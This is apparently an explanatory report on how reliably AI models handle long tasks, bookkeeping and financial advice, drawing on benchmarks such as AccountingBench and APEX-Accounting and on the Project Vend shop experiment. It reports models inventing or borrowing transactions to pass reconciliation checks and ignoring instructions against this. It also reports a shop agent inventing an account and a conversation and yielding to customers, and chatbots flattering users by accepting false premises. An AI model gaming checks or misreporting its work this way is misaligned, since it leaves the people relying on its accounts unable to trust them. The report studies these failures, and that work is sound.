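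Without extra text, the model made no numbering errors in 20 runs totaling 8,000 lines. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the numbering went wrong in all 20 runs on each of two machines. The model's accuracy at addition did not clearly change. Adding relevant text, a list of the codes already seen, helped the model spot duplicates but also broke the numbering in every run.

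A wrong line number tended to persist. In a separate experiment, Serval raised one line number by 10 in the model's history. In all 20 runs, the model correctly added one at each step but started from the wrong number, so every later line number was wrong. When Serval put a reminder of the true number before each later message, all 20 runs returned to the right count within two steps.

The reminders also prevented errors when the model was repeatedly disrupted. Without reminders, the numbering failed in 15 of 20 runs of 200 steps with irrelevant text before each message. It failed in none when an exact reminder followed the irrelevant text, and in 19 when meaningless text of the same length replaced the reminder. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, five never recovered and four recovered for a while but went wrong again.

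A program counted the messages and generated the reminders, so the experiment shows that the model could use a correct count but doesn't show whether it could keep count itself. An office could likewise calculate the balance with ordinary software and insert it before every step. Serval tested one kind of ledger, and a reasoning model might have done better.

Duplicate detection got worse even without extra text. The error rate rose from 0.2% per step in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second. Some of these errors were missed duplicates of records from 150 or 300 steps earlier. Others were new records wrongly flagged as duplicates, which rose from one in 3,860 to 39 in 3,740. In a real ledger, a missed duplicate could mean paying an invoice twice, and a false alarm could leave a supplier unpaid.

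### An agent's half-life

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their length by how long they take skilled people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers estimate how long an expert needs for each task, have agents attempt the tasks, and fit a curve that predicts success from the human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. An agent with a 27-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours, though the agent's own working time may differ.

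Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for METR's early results. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its success rate then declines like a radioactive material, with the 50% horizon h as its half-life:

P(success on a task of length t) = 0.5^(t/h)

In Ord's model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The model uses LeCun's formula but measures task length in minutes of human work instead of tokens. Ord chose it because it fitted the data. It matched METR's results about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. For example, METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% success rate on tasks that take people 59 minutes. From that figure, Ord's model predicts an 80% success rate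 on 19-minute tasks, while METR estimated 80% on 15-minute tasks.

Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes. The model also implies that agents can achieve higher reliability only on much shorter tasks. The horizon at 90% success is about one-seventh of the 50% horizon, and at 99% it is about one-seventieth. Each additional nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by ten again.

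People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. The figures also combined people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

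### Do failure rates fall during a task?

In early 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how long parts last. With h again as the 50% horizon, it is

P(success on a task of length t) = 0.5^((t/h)^κ)

If the shape parameter κ is 1, the failure rate is constant, as Ord had assumed. If κ is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, and if κ is above 1, it rises, as it does in a machine that wears out. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted Hamilton's finding that κ was below 1 for every model and dropped the constant rate. κ was around 0.6 for most AI agents and about 0.37 for people.

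With the 50% horizon fixed, a lower κ means more success on very long tasks but less on short ones, because more of the failures come early. A business that wants short jobs done almost perfectly would therefore do better with a constant failure rate than with one that falls as the task goes on.

Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (November 2026) showed that Hamilton's curve can't establish what happens during a task, because it compares different tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours, half are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and the failure rate for each kind stays constant over time. The average success rate is then 75% for one-hour tasks, 52% for four-hour tasks and 47% for eight-hour tasks. This average drops steeply and then levels off, as it would if the failure rate fell during a task, but here it levels off because nearly all the longer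 tasks that agents complete are easy ones.

Zhao's remedy is to run each task more than once. If the failure rate within a task is constant, succeeding twice at the same one-hour task should be as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. This holds even if tasks vary in difficulty, provided the mix of difficulties is the same at both lengths. One success at the two-hour task should be more likely if the failure rate falls during a task, and less likely if it rises.

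Zhao's main analyses of METR's data found no evidence of a falling rate. In the older data, the results for five leading models suggested a rising rate. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. A rising rate would fit the idea that errors lead to more errors, but it could also mean that difficulty increases faster than human time. Zhao concludes that settling the question requires testing the same task at several lengths.

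Zhao also cites an analysis of task length and consistency. It found that tasks had to be about 2.4 times shorter for a 50% chance of succeeding in four out of four attempts than for a 50% chance of succeeding in a single attempt.

### From 27 hours to a few minutes

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026), reports 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The table illustrates the shorter horizons that figure would imply at higher success rates, which METR did not measure. The last column uses the type of curve METR fits, with a slope that makes the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

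| Success rate needed | Constant failure rate | Weibull curve, κ = 0.7 | METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 5.3 hours | 6.8 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 4 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2 minutes | 9 seconds | 2 minutes |

For the constant rate, the 99% figure is 27 hours × ln 0.99 / ln 0.5, or about 23 minutes. For the Weibull curve, we raise the ratio of logarithms to the power 1/0.7 before multiplying by 27 hours, which gives about 4 minutes. The three curves roughly agree at 80% but differ by a factor of six at 99%.

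The data can't show which curve is right, because both curves fit almost equally well where most of the evidence lies. When Hamilton fitted them to the same results, the Weibull's 99% horizon was one-twentieth as long as that of METR's type of curve. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

More data would help, but showing 99% success at one task length would take about 300 independent tasks without a failure, by the same reasoning as for the airline agents. METR's two earlier collections contained 170 and 228 tasks across all lengths.

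The time a task takes a person is also a poor guide to its difficulty for models in the range that matters here. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly increased between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A 4-minute task may also be nearly as risky for an agent as a 23-minute one, which none of the three curves allows for.

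The human task times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimates that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

### How quickly the horizons grow

The growth rate is better established than the horizons. Ord's first paper used a doubling time of seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) put it at about 4.3 months (131 days) for models released since 2023. Kinniment and colleagues now estimate about 3.6 months. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version, because an error that scales all the horizons by the same factor leaves their growth rate unchanged.

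Ord notes that κ had changed little as models improved. If that continues, the 99% horizon doubles as quickly as the 50% one. If the doubling time also stays at 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would grow from 23 minutes to an hour in about 5 months with a constant failure rate, or from 4 minutes to an hour in about 14 months with the Weibull curve. Reaching an hour at 99.9% would take about 17 months with a constant failure rate or 31 with the Weibull curve. The choice of curve therefore changes the estimate by about 9 months at 99% and 14 months at 99.9%.

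The horizons of models that write one token at a time have grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours. This is strong evidence against the idea that multiplying errors puts a fixed limit on such models.

The trend applies to the kind of task METR tests, which is mostly software work with answers a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports weaker results on tasks that need judgment. For example, models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

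Horizons may also be much shorter in everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. The comparison covers research work, which is messier than most bookkeeping, so the ratios can't be used to correct horizons for an accounts office. But with a gap that large, the office has good reason to test an agent on its own month-end tasks, at their full length, before relying on a published horizon.

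## How models perform at keeping accounts

Accountants record every transaction in at least two accounts, a method called double-entry bookkeeping. If a software company pays $1,200 in January for a year's insurance, its cash account falls by $1,200 and its prepaid insurance account rises by $1,200. Each month, the accountant moves $100 from prepaid insurance to expenses. The two sides of every entry must match, which exposes some mistakes but not an entry in the wrong account. If a bookkeeper records the whole $1,200 as a January expense, the books still balance, but January's profit is $1,100 too low and the profit in each of the next 11 months is $100 too high.

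At the end of each month, accountants close the books. They record any missing entries, including accruals, which are estimates of costs that suppliers haven't billed yet. They also reconcile the accounts, which means comparing each balance with an outside record, such as a bank statement, and explaining any difference. The closing balances become the next month's opening balances, so any uncaught error carries over.

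### A year of one company's books

In July 2025 Penrose, a team of AI researchers in New York, published AccountingBench, a test in which models closed the books of a real software company month by month. According to Penrose's launch statement on Hacker News, the data covered a year and came from the company's payment, card, payroll and banking services.

Members of the team explained the set-up in another discussion on frontpage. The models could query the company's database, write and run Python programs, and save those programs as new tools. The ledger held eight months of earlier transactions, which showed how the company categorised its costs. Penrose cleared each model's context every month, but the model could look up its past decisions. A certified public accountant's balances served as the baseline.

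After the first month's close, the strongest models, Claude 4 and Grok 4, had balances within 1% of the accountant's. Later in the year, their balances were off by more than 15%, about half a million dollars, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025). Penrose ran each model three times and charted the run with the highest final accuracy, so a typical run was probably worse.

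Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so a balance can be within 1% of the correct figure even when far more than 1% of the entries are wrong. Some errors don't affect the bank balance. Claude, for example, recorded a web-hosting bill as a software subscription instead of a direct cost of providing the company's service. That leaves cash and final profit unchanged but makes the margin on sales look better than it is.

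The team thought the models did well in the first month because the opening balances were correct and the models could copy the treatment of similar past transactions. In later months, a model might find that a bank account's opening balance differed from the statement by more than $100,000. It would then either do nothing or make a quick first pass without removing duplicates, which left the next month's balances worse. Penrose cleared the conversation every month but the wrong balances stayed in the ledger, so the decline can't be explained entirely by self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more errors after reading its own.

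### Making the numbers agree

The models often passed Penrose's reconciliation checks, even as their books got worse, by inventing transactions or pulling in unrelated ones to cover the difference. One model wrote in its log, "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference." Penrose's explicit instructions against this reduced it at first, but the models eventually ignored them. A reader of the results noticed that a few models gave up instead. That would be better for an office, since a clerk can investigate a difference that is still visible.

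Penrose claimed that a human accountant would never do this. Readers replied that bookkeepers do it often enough to have a name for it, the plug entry.

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether models leave contradictions unresolved. It used 710 sets of invoices, bank statements and other documents for invented businesses. In 230 sets, the documents contradicted each other, for example because an invoice's total didn't match its line items. The model was supposed to report the contradiction and leave the balance sheet empty. Six models detected a problem in 80% of attempts and identified the right kind of contradiction in 72%. These results are better than AccountingBench might lead one to expect, but the instructions explicitly told the models to report any inconsistency.

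Pressure to make the totals agree made the models worse at identifying contradictions in the documents. In one experiment, software added up the model's entries, showed the model where the result differed from the balance sheet it had reported, and let it revise once. The share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points in the three models tested. But the share of contradictory cases identified fell by 52 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 17 points for Qwen 3 235B and 13 points for Gemini 3 Flash. With only 23 contradictory cases, those drops amount to about 12, 4 and 3 cases, and the smallest could be due to chance. Tumpati and colleagues suggest that a list of differences steers the model towards removing them when it should be checking whether the documents can be reconciled at all.

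### Right entries, wrong totals

In January 2025, *Evaluating Financial Literacy of Large Language Models* reported that models writing ledger entries often miscalculated and misread the financial situation. The entries have since improved considerably, but the balances calculated from them are less dependable.

On the 480 cases without contradictions, Tumpati and colleagues compared the balance sheet each model reported with the one that follows from its own entries. DeepSeek Chat's entries led to exactly the right balance sheet in 47.3% of cases, but it reported the right one in only 6.7%. The gap between the two measures was 26 to 31 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In all these cases, ordinary software could have added up the entries correctly. GPT-5 scored about 46% on both measures, which was the highest score for reported balance sheets.

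Across the 480 cases, Gemini 3 Flash's most common error was citing the wrong supporting documents, which it did for 3,890 entries. It also left out 1,033 entries and added 584 that didn't belong. It made only 202 arithmetic errors and chose the wrong account 85 times. An entry with the right amount and the wrong invoice may leave the balance sheet correct, but an auditor can't verify it. Stronger instructions to cite the right documents barely helped, but removing all the irrelevant ones helped a lot.

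Gemini 3 Flash got around 90% of the easiest balance sheets right and almost none of the hardest, which combined features such as leases, foreign currency and deferred tax. All six models tested are weaker than the leading models of late 2026, and GPT-5 ran with little reasoning. The documents were also cleaner than those in a real office, with no handwriting or missing pages.

### Month-end tasks in 2026

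*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test of stronger models, which had tools and plenty of room to reason. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to test AI models, built the test with Ramp, which sells finance software. Experienced accountants wrote 160 tasks set at the end of a month in ten invented companies. Each task required an average of 7.5 files, which the model had to find for itself, and had about 14 pass-or-fail criteria.

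Claude Fable 5 came first of nine models, meeting 56.4% of the criteria. Its scores were similar across the four kinds of task.

| Kind of task | Criteria met by Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| Reconciling two sources | 59.4% |
| Posting transactions, bills and invoices | 58.6% |
| Explaining differences from budget or earlier periods | 56.8% |
| Preparing schedules and accruals | 51.0% |

Meeting most of the criteria is much easier than getting a whole task right. With eight attempts at each task, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 produced a fully correct answer at least once on 21.5% of tasks, the highest share of any model. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most consistent model, got only 2.6% of tasks right all eight times. On 93 of the 160 tasks, no model ever produced a fully correct answer.

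The 2.6% understates how well models keep accounts, because of both the grading and the choice of tasks. Another language model graded the answers, and it accepted 97.4% of the criteria that an answer met. If its errors were independent, a flawless answer to a task with ten criteria would pass 77% of the time, and eight flawless answers would all pass only 12% of the time. The errors probably cluster on a few ambiguous criteria, which would reduce the effect, but a score that requires all eight attempts to pass is still very sensitive to grading errors. Benchek and colleagues also selected the tasks because three earlier models had scored badly on them. The result therefore can't be used to estimate how often a model would close an ordinary company's books correctly.

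Accountants developed a list of failure types, and a language model used it to sort 74 low-scoring attempts by the three best models. None of the 74 failed because of a problem with the tools. Depending on the model, 59% to 79% of the failures were errors of reasoning, often made after the model had found the right documents. Fable 5, for example, treated a program director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted money. In seven cases, a model worked out a correct result and then dropped or contradicted it in the final answer.

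A reconciliation can also succeed while the books are wrong. A law firm had recorded $23,500 in fees for outside lawyers as an expense, although its rules treated them as money advanced for a client. Muse Spark 1.1 compared the list of client advances with the ledger, found $0 in both, and concluded that the ledger needed no correction. The totals agreed because the fees were missing from both. The model had not opened the document that showed how to treat the fees.

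Newer models probably do better. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, the test's online leaderboard, lists a top score of 71.5%, but it covers 100 tasks instead of 160, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. In Artificial Analysis' *Finance & Accounting Index*, which is independent of accounting-software companies, Claude Opus 5.5 scores highest at 59, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 57. A combined index can be used to rank models, but it doesn't show how often a complete set of accounts will be right.

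### Tests by companies that sell accounting software

The most widely reported accounting score comes from DualEntry, which sells accounting software. DualEntry's *AI Accounting Benchmark* (2026), a March press release, announced a test of 19 models on 101 tasks, in which the best model, GPT-5.4, got 77.3% right. *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)* (Abaza, 2026) reports that the company had tested 42 models by August, and that Grok 4.5 led with 84.2%.

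The tasks in *AI Still Fails One-Third of Real Accounting Tasks* (Chun, 2026) are short and separate. Each answer counted as right or wrong, with no partial credit, and models carried nothing forward from one task to the next. The test therefore can't detect the build-up of errors that ruined the later months in AccountingBench. Thirteen of the 101 tasks are multiple-choice questions about accounting concepts.

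Models appear to be better at recording transactions than at closing the books. DualEntry's *Claude Opus 4.7 Dethrones GPT-5.4 on Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026) reports that in April, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 92% on classifying transactions and writing journal entries but 50% on the month-end close. These categories are small, with about 24 of 26 questions correct in the first and 6 of 12 in the second. The difference is less clear in APEX-Accounting, where Fable 5 did about as well at reconciling as at posting transactions. Posting in that benchmark required finding the right documents and applying the company's policies, which takes much more than choosing an account from a list.

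Changes in the test make the rise from 77.3% to 84.2% hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.6% on an earlier leaderboard, DualEntry's *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026), and 80.2% in Abaza's August list. A finished model doesn't improve by 42 points on its own, so DualEntry must have run or scored the test differently. The ranking at the top is also uncertain, because Grok 4.5 leads the next two models by one question, and a score near 84% on 101 questions has a margin of error of about seven points.

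DualEntry concludes that models need validation and controls around them. Evidence from other tests supports this, but DualEntry sells such controls and so has an interest in that conclusion.

Digits, another seller, compares general models with its own product. *Beyond the AI Hype* (Hapke, Pu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that no general model exceeded 73% accuracy and that Digits' system did significantly better. The company's more recent *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* compares models, outsourced accountants and Digits' product on the same 2,000 transactions from four businesses, with the results scored by an independent panel of accountants. The title's claim is based entirely on classifying transactions, which is only the start of closing a month's books.

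A small test of tax work went further by having the model enter the transactions itself. Kurkiewicz (2026), in *GLM 5.2 is (nearly) as accurate as a human book-keeper*, gave an open-weight Chinese model the company Vineyard Finance's own records for one quarter. GLM 5.2 entered 59 transactions in 68 minutes for $2.73, and its figure for the sales tax due differed by 7 pence from the one in the human-prepared books. The model received the receipts and notes explaining any unusual circumstances, whereas the people who prepared the original return had also searched for the invoices and worked out those circumstances themselves. One return from one small company can't establish an error rate, and errors that cancel out can still leave a correct total, but the result suggests that models can already do much of a simple return when somebody else has gathered the facts.

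### Checking other people's accounts

In auditing, the accounts already exist and the model has to find errors in them. *FinAuditing* (Thrift, 2026) describes a benchmark of 1,102 questions based on 218 real company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The questions concern errors in the filings' structured data, such as figures that don't add up to the reported total. Models scored under 14%.

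*AuditBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined real financial tables with invented transactions and asked models to carry out a five-stage audit. The models struggled to explain the errors, cite the relevant accounting standards and complete a whole audit. Both benchmarks tested models that are now old, and an agent that can run code could check many of the sums in a filing exactly. But deciding which standard an entry breaks is closer to the judgments the best models got wrong in APEX-Accounting.

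### Compared with human accountants

People make many mistakes in this work too. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports that Mercor hired 12 licensed junior accountants to do simplified versions of APEX-Accounting tasks without AI. They averaged about 37%, with individual scores ranging from 0% to about 90%, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes.

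Models have improved quickly on the same tasks. GPT-4o scored close to zero, o3 passed the accountants' average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 reached about 69%.

This is strong evidence that a leading model can beat a junior accountant at a well-defined task of moderate length, but much weaker evidence about how often the model would fail in an office, because the experiment used only four tasks. Even if all 20 attempts had been on different tasks, a perfect record would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. The same model, Claude Opus 5, scored 72.3% on DualEntry's questions.

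The accountants' 37% isn't an error rate for real company accounts either, because they worked on invented companies they had never seen. A staff accountant knows the business and can ask a colleague what a payment was for. Benchek and colleagues left out tasks that need such questions, and they acknowledge that this removes a skill accountants use constantly. In many offices, a second person also reviews the work before the month closes, as happened with Vineyard Finance's return.

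Other tests don't measure human error. In AccountingBench, the accountant's balances were the answer key, so the human error rate was zero by definition. Any mistake the accountant made would have counted against the models. A fair comparison would give accountants and current models the same year of records, let both ask questions, and have a third party score every month's balances.

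## How models perform at financial advice and decisions

Many questions about money, unlike the closing balance of an account, have more than one right answer. Two competent advisers can recommend emergency funds of different sizes to the same family without either being wrong. Tests of financial advice therefore have to separate differences of opinion from errors, such as an invented tax rule, which is wrong for every client.

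### Seven chatbots and three households

In August 2025, three researchers put the same questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity. Swarn Chatterjee and Brenda Cude, both at the University of Georgia, and Gianni Nicolini, at Tor Vergata in Rome, published the results in the *Journal of Financial Planning* in June 2026. The three questions, as Peat (2026) describes them in *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?*, were:

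- how much a 30-year-old earning $100,000, with an unemployed spouse, two children and no mortgage, should keep in emergency savings
- how a person in the same position, with a low tolerance for risk, should invest $300,000
- what share of their savings a retired couple should withdraw each year

The researchers then repeated each question, changing only the race and gender of the head of the household.

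Chatbots recommended emergency funds ranging from $19,500 to $37,500, according to Quartz (2026). A common rule of thumb is to save three to six months' spending, which is $18,750 to $37,500 for a family that spends $6,250 a month, so every chatbot could have been applying the same rule. Still, a family that asks only one chatbot could get a target nearly twice as high as another chatbot's.

The chatbots agreed more about retirement, where most followed the traditional rule of withdrawing 4% of savings a year. Peat reports that all seven recommended 4% to everybody, while Quartz reports that two suggested 5% to some households. On savings of $500,000, the difference between 4% and 5% is $5,000 a year.

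Race and gender had large effects on some portfolios. DeepSeek recommended 75% bonds to the household headed by an African American man and 30% to those headed by a White man or a White woman. On $300,000, that is $225,000 in bonds instead of $90,000 for people with the same income, family and attitude to risk. Meta AI recommended the most bonds to the White woman and the most shares to the African American man.

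Some of these differences could have a reason. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds to women and African Americans, and Chatterjee suggests this might reflect an assumption that a minority worker would need longer to find a new job. But a client can't judge an assumption that isn't in the answer. Some differences may also be due to chance, since a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. The researchers considered the advice sound overall. The models behind those free versions are now more than a year old.

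### Good habits and sudden changes

Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* describes research on where a chatbot's advice would lead over many years. The research found that models encourage people to save more, spread their investments and take less risk as they age, but are worse at adjusting to a shock such as unemployment and let portfolios drift.

A portfolio drifts from its intended mix because investments grow at different rates. Suppose a client puts $60,000 in shares and $40,000 in bonds. If the shares rise by half and the bonds stay flat, the client has $90,000 in shares out of $130,000, or 69% instead of the intended 60%. An adviser would suggest moving $12,000 from shares into bonds. A model that leaves the portfolio alone exposes the client to more risk than they chose, even though each earlier recommendation was sensible.

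The wording of the question affects the advice too. Blumberg (2026), in *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice*, reports that prompts written by women or by people who know less about finance led to advice that would build less wealth. According to MIT Sloan, instructions that drew on economic theory and included assumptions about the person's finances improved the advice on spending and saving, but not on rebalancing. Writing such instructions takes financial knowledge, so the people who can do it probably need the advice less than most.

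### Why Saturn's models failed 57% of the time

The most widely reported test of financial advice comes from Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to financial advisers. Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) covers 18 models and 121 questions about pensions, tax, debt and savings. Saturn asked each question five times and left one retired model out of the headline figures, and the other 17 failed 57% of the time on average (Randall, 2026, *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*).

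In Saturn's test, an answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. If a model had a 90% chance of including each required item, independently of the others, it would pass a question with eight items only 43% of the time (0.9⁸), which is also the average pass rate in the test. It would pass a question with 20 items 12% of the time, the same as the average on the test's hard questions.

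Saturn also sorted the failures by type. Multiplying each type's share of the failures by 57% gives its share of all answers.

| Result | Share of failures | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | – | 43% |
| Left something out | 55.5% | 32% |
| Invented a rule | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| Used an out-of-date rule | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Other failures | 36.1% | 21% |

More than half the failures were omissions, which a headline about "wrong" answers doesn't distinguish from false statements. An omission can still be expensive if the missing item is a tax deadline. Invented rules were rarer but harder to excuse. They appeared in about one answer in 29, stated as confidently as the rest.

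Larger and newer models did much better. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small free model, failed 82% of the time, while Claude Opus 5, a large paid model using written reasoning, failed 39% of the time. On average, free models failed 63% of the time and paid models 49%. Even Opus 5 failed 67% of the hard questions, which combined several tax rules with precise figures. Some models failed 99% of them, according to Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026).

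Saturn has more than 750 advice firms as customers, so it benefits if the public distrusts general chatbots. It also marked answers more strictly than most clients would. Human advisers marked under the same rule would fail some questions too, so the 57% doesn't measure the gap between a chatbot and a professional. The large difference between models is more informative, because Saturn marked them all the same way.

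### A £25,000 allowance

The consumer group Which? found that ChatGPT missed a simple condition when suggesting investments. In the UK, people can put up to £20,000 a year into Isas, accounts whose interest and gains are tax-free. In *Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin describes asking ChatGPT how to invest a "£25k annual Isa allowance". ChatGPT suggested investments without pointing out that this was above the limit.

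A saver who followed the advice would have paid in £5,000 too much, and the excess would not have been tax-free. If that £5,000 earned 5% interest, or £250 a year, someone who owed 40% tax on all the interest would pay £100 a year and would also have to correct the account. The investments ChatGPT suggested might each have been reasonable, but it wrongly accepted the limit stated in the question. This fits the tendency of models trained on human ratings to agree with their users.

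Pension errors can cost far more. In Saturn's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave pension advice that could have led to a £17,500 tax charge, as Chen (2026) reports in *Your AI Advisor Is Wrong 57% of the Time*. If asking a chatbot saves a £350 adviser's fee, a £17,500 error loses 50 times as much as a right answer saves. By the formula given earlier, a saver should then follow the answer only if it is more than 98% likely to be right.

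### People with no adviser

Only about 9% of UK adults receive regulated financial advice, according to 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the *Financial Times*. Without a chatbot, many of the others would realistically search the web or get no advice. A chatbot that explains why to save for emergencies, spread investments and start a pension early could leave them better off, even if it can't be trusted with a tax calculation.

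Bisaha (2026), in *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?*, reports that experts think AI can get the fundamentals right but may struggle with nuance. Sarah Coles of the investment platform AJ Bell considers it useful for budgeting, basic research and finding where a household overspends. Users can check and correct this work before moving any money. Coles also says some advisers now hear from clients asking whether a chatbot's strange suggestion has already done harm.

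It is unclear how often financial advice from chatbots does harm. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults from Pearl.com, a platform for professional services, 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following such advice, according to PBS News' *When managing your money, take a chatbot's 'confidence' with a grain of salt* (2026). People may blame a chatbot for an ordinary fall in the market, and the figure doesn't include what others gained. A better study would take people who have no adviser, give chatbots to some of them, and compare the two groups' finances a few years later.

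### Choosing consistently

Good decisions also require consistency. A recommendation shouldn't depend on whether the client mentions shares or bonds first, or on whether a fund "keeps 90% of its value" or "loses 10%" in a bad year. Preferences shouldn't be circular either. Suppose an agent prefers fund A to fund B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay £10 to switch to a fund it prefers. Starting with A, it pays to switch to C, then to B, then back to A, spending £30 to end up with the fund it started with.

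Two models can disagree even if each is consistent. For example, one may always favour caution and the other growth. DeepSeek's two bond recommendations are better evidence of inconsistency, because the same product gave different advice to otherwise identical households.

*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) describes a larger experiment in which GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 chose a conservative, balanced or aggressive portfolio for each of the same 1,000 invented investors. The investors varied in risk tolerance, time horizon and other attributes, including demographic ones. This variation lets researchers estimate how much each attribute affects a model's choice while allowing for the others. Because all three models received the same profiles, differences between their choices can't come from differences between investors.

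Human advisers disagree as well, so the disagreement reported in the study, subtitled "Same Client, Different Advice", is mainly a warning to clients who consult a single model. This kind of experiment can also detect a more serious problem, which is a model that responds to gender when it should respond only to the client's goals. The experiment can't detect circular preferences, because the model always chooses from the same three portfolios.

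### A shop in Anthropic's lunchroom

An agent that runs a business has to make hundreds of connected decisions and deal with the consequences. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments. The agent chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on the office chat system, while people did the physical work.

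The agent found unusual products quickly but lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It also bought metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid, because it quoted prices without looking up the cost.

"Illogical" is a common word for such choices, but it covers several different faults. The shop's two phases provide examples of each:

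- a false fact: for a time, the agent told customers to send payments to an account it had invented
- a missed condition: it was ready to fix a price for onions to be bought months later, a kind of contract that a US law of 1958 bans
- an inconsistent preference: a second agent, added as its manager, cut discounts but tripled refunds, which cost the shop more
- a lost thread: the first agent announced that it would stop offering discount codes, then offered them again within days
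- giving way to a customer: employees talked it into price cuts and free goods, including a metal cube

Showing the agent what an item cost can keep it from unknowingly selling the item at a loss, but does much less to stop a customer from persuading it to give the item away. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to agree.

In one episode, the agent invented a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. It later told customers that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Nobody has established why this happened.

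In the second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, the shop used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The agent could now see what each item had cost, track orders and use a web browser. The shop now had few weeks with a loss. One of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic.

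The manager helped less, rejecting more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approving about eight times as many. Both agents ran on the same model, so the manager tended to miss what the shopkeeper missed. A person also had to approve purchases, because Anthropic still gave the shopkeeper no way to pay suppliers. The better results therefore came from newer models, better tools and human help together, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

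Anthropic then let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* test the system. According to Futurism, the agent started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Reporters persuaded it to give away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Most customers of an ordinary shop wouldn't try so hard, but an agent that deals with the public will meet some who do, and they can share any trick that works.

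Andon Labs has since opened a full shop in San Francisco with an AI manager called Luna. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written. The dismissal may have been reasonable, but Luna's need for a reminder is more worrying, because an employer who applies a rule only when someone remembers it can't treat staff equally.

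### A simulated year of vending

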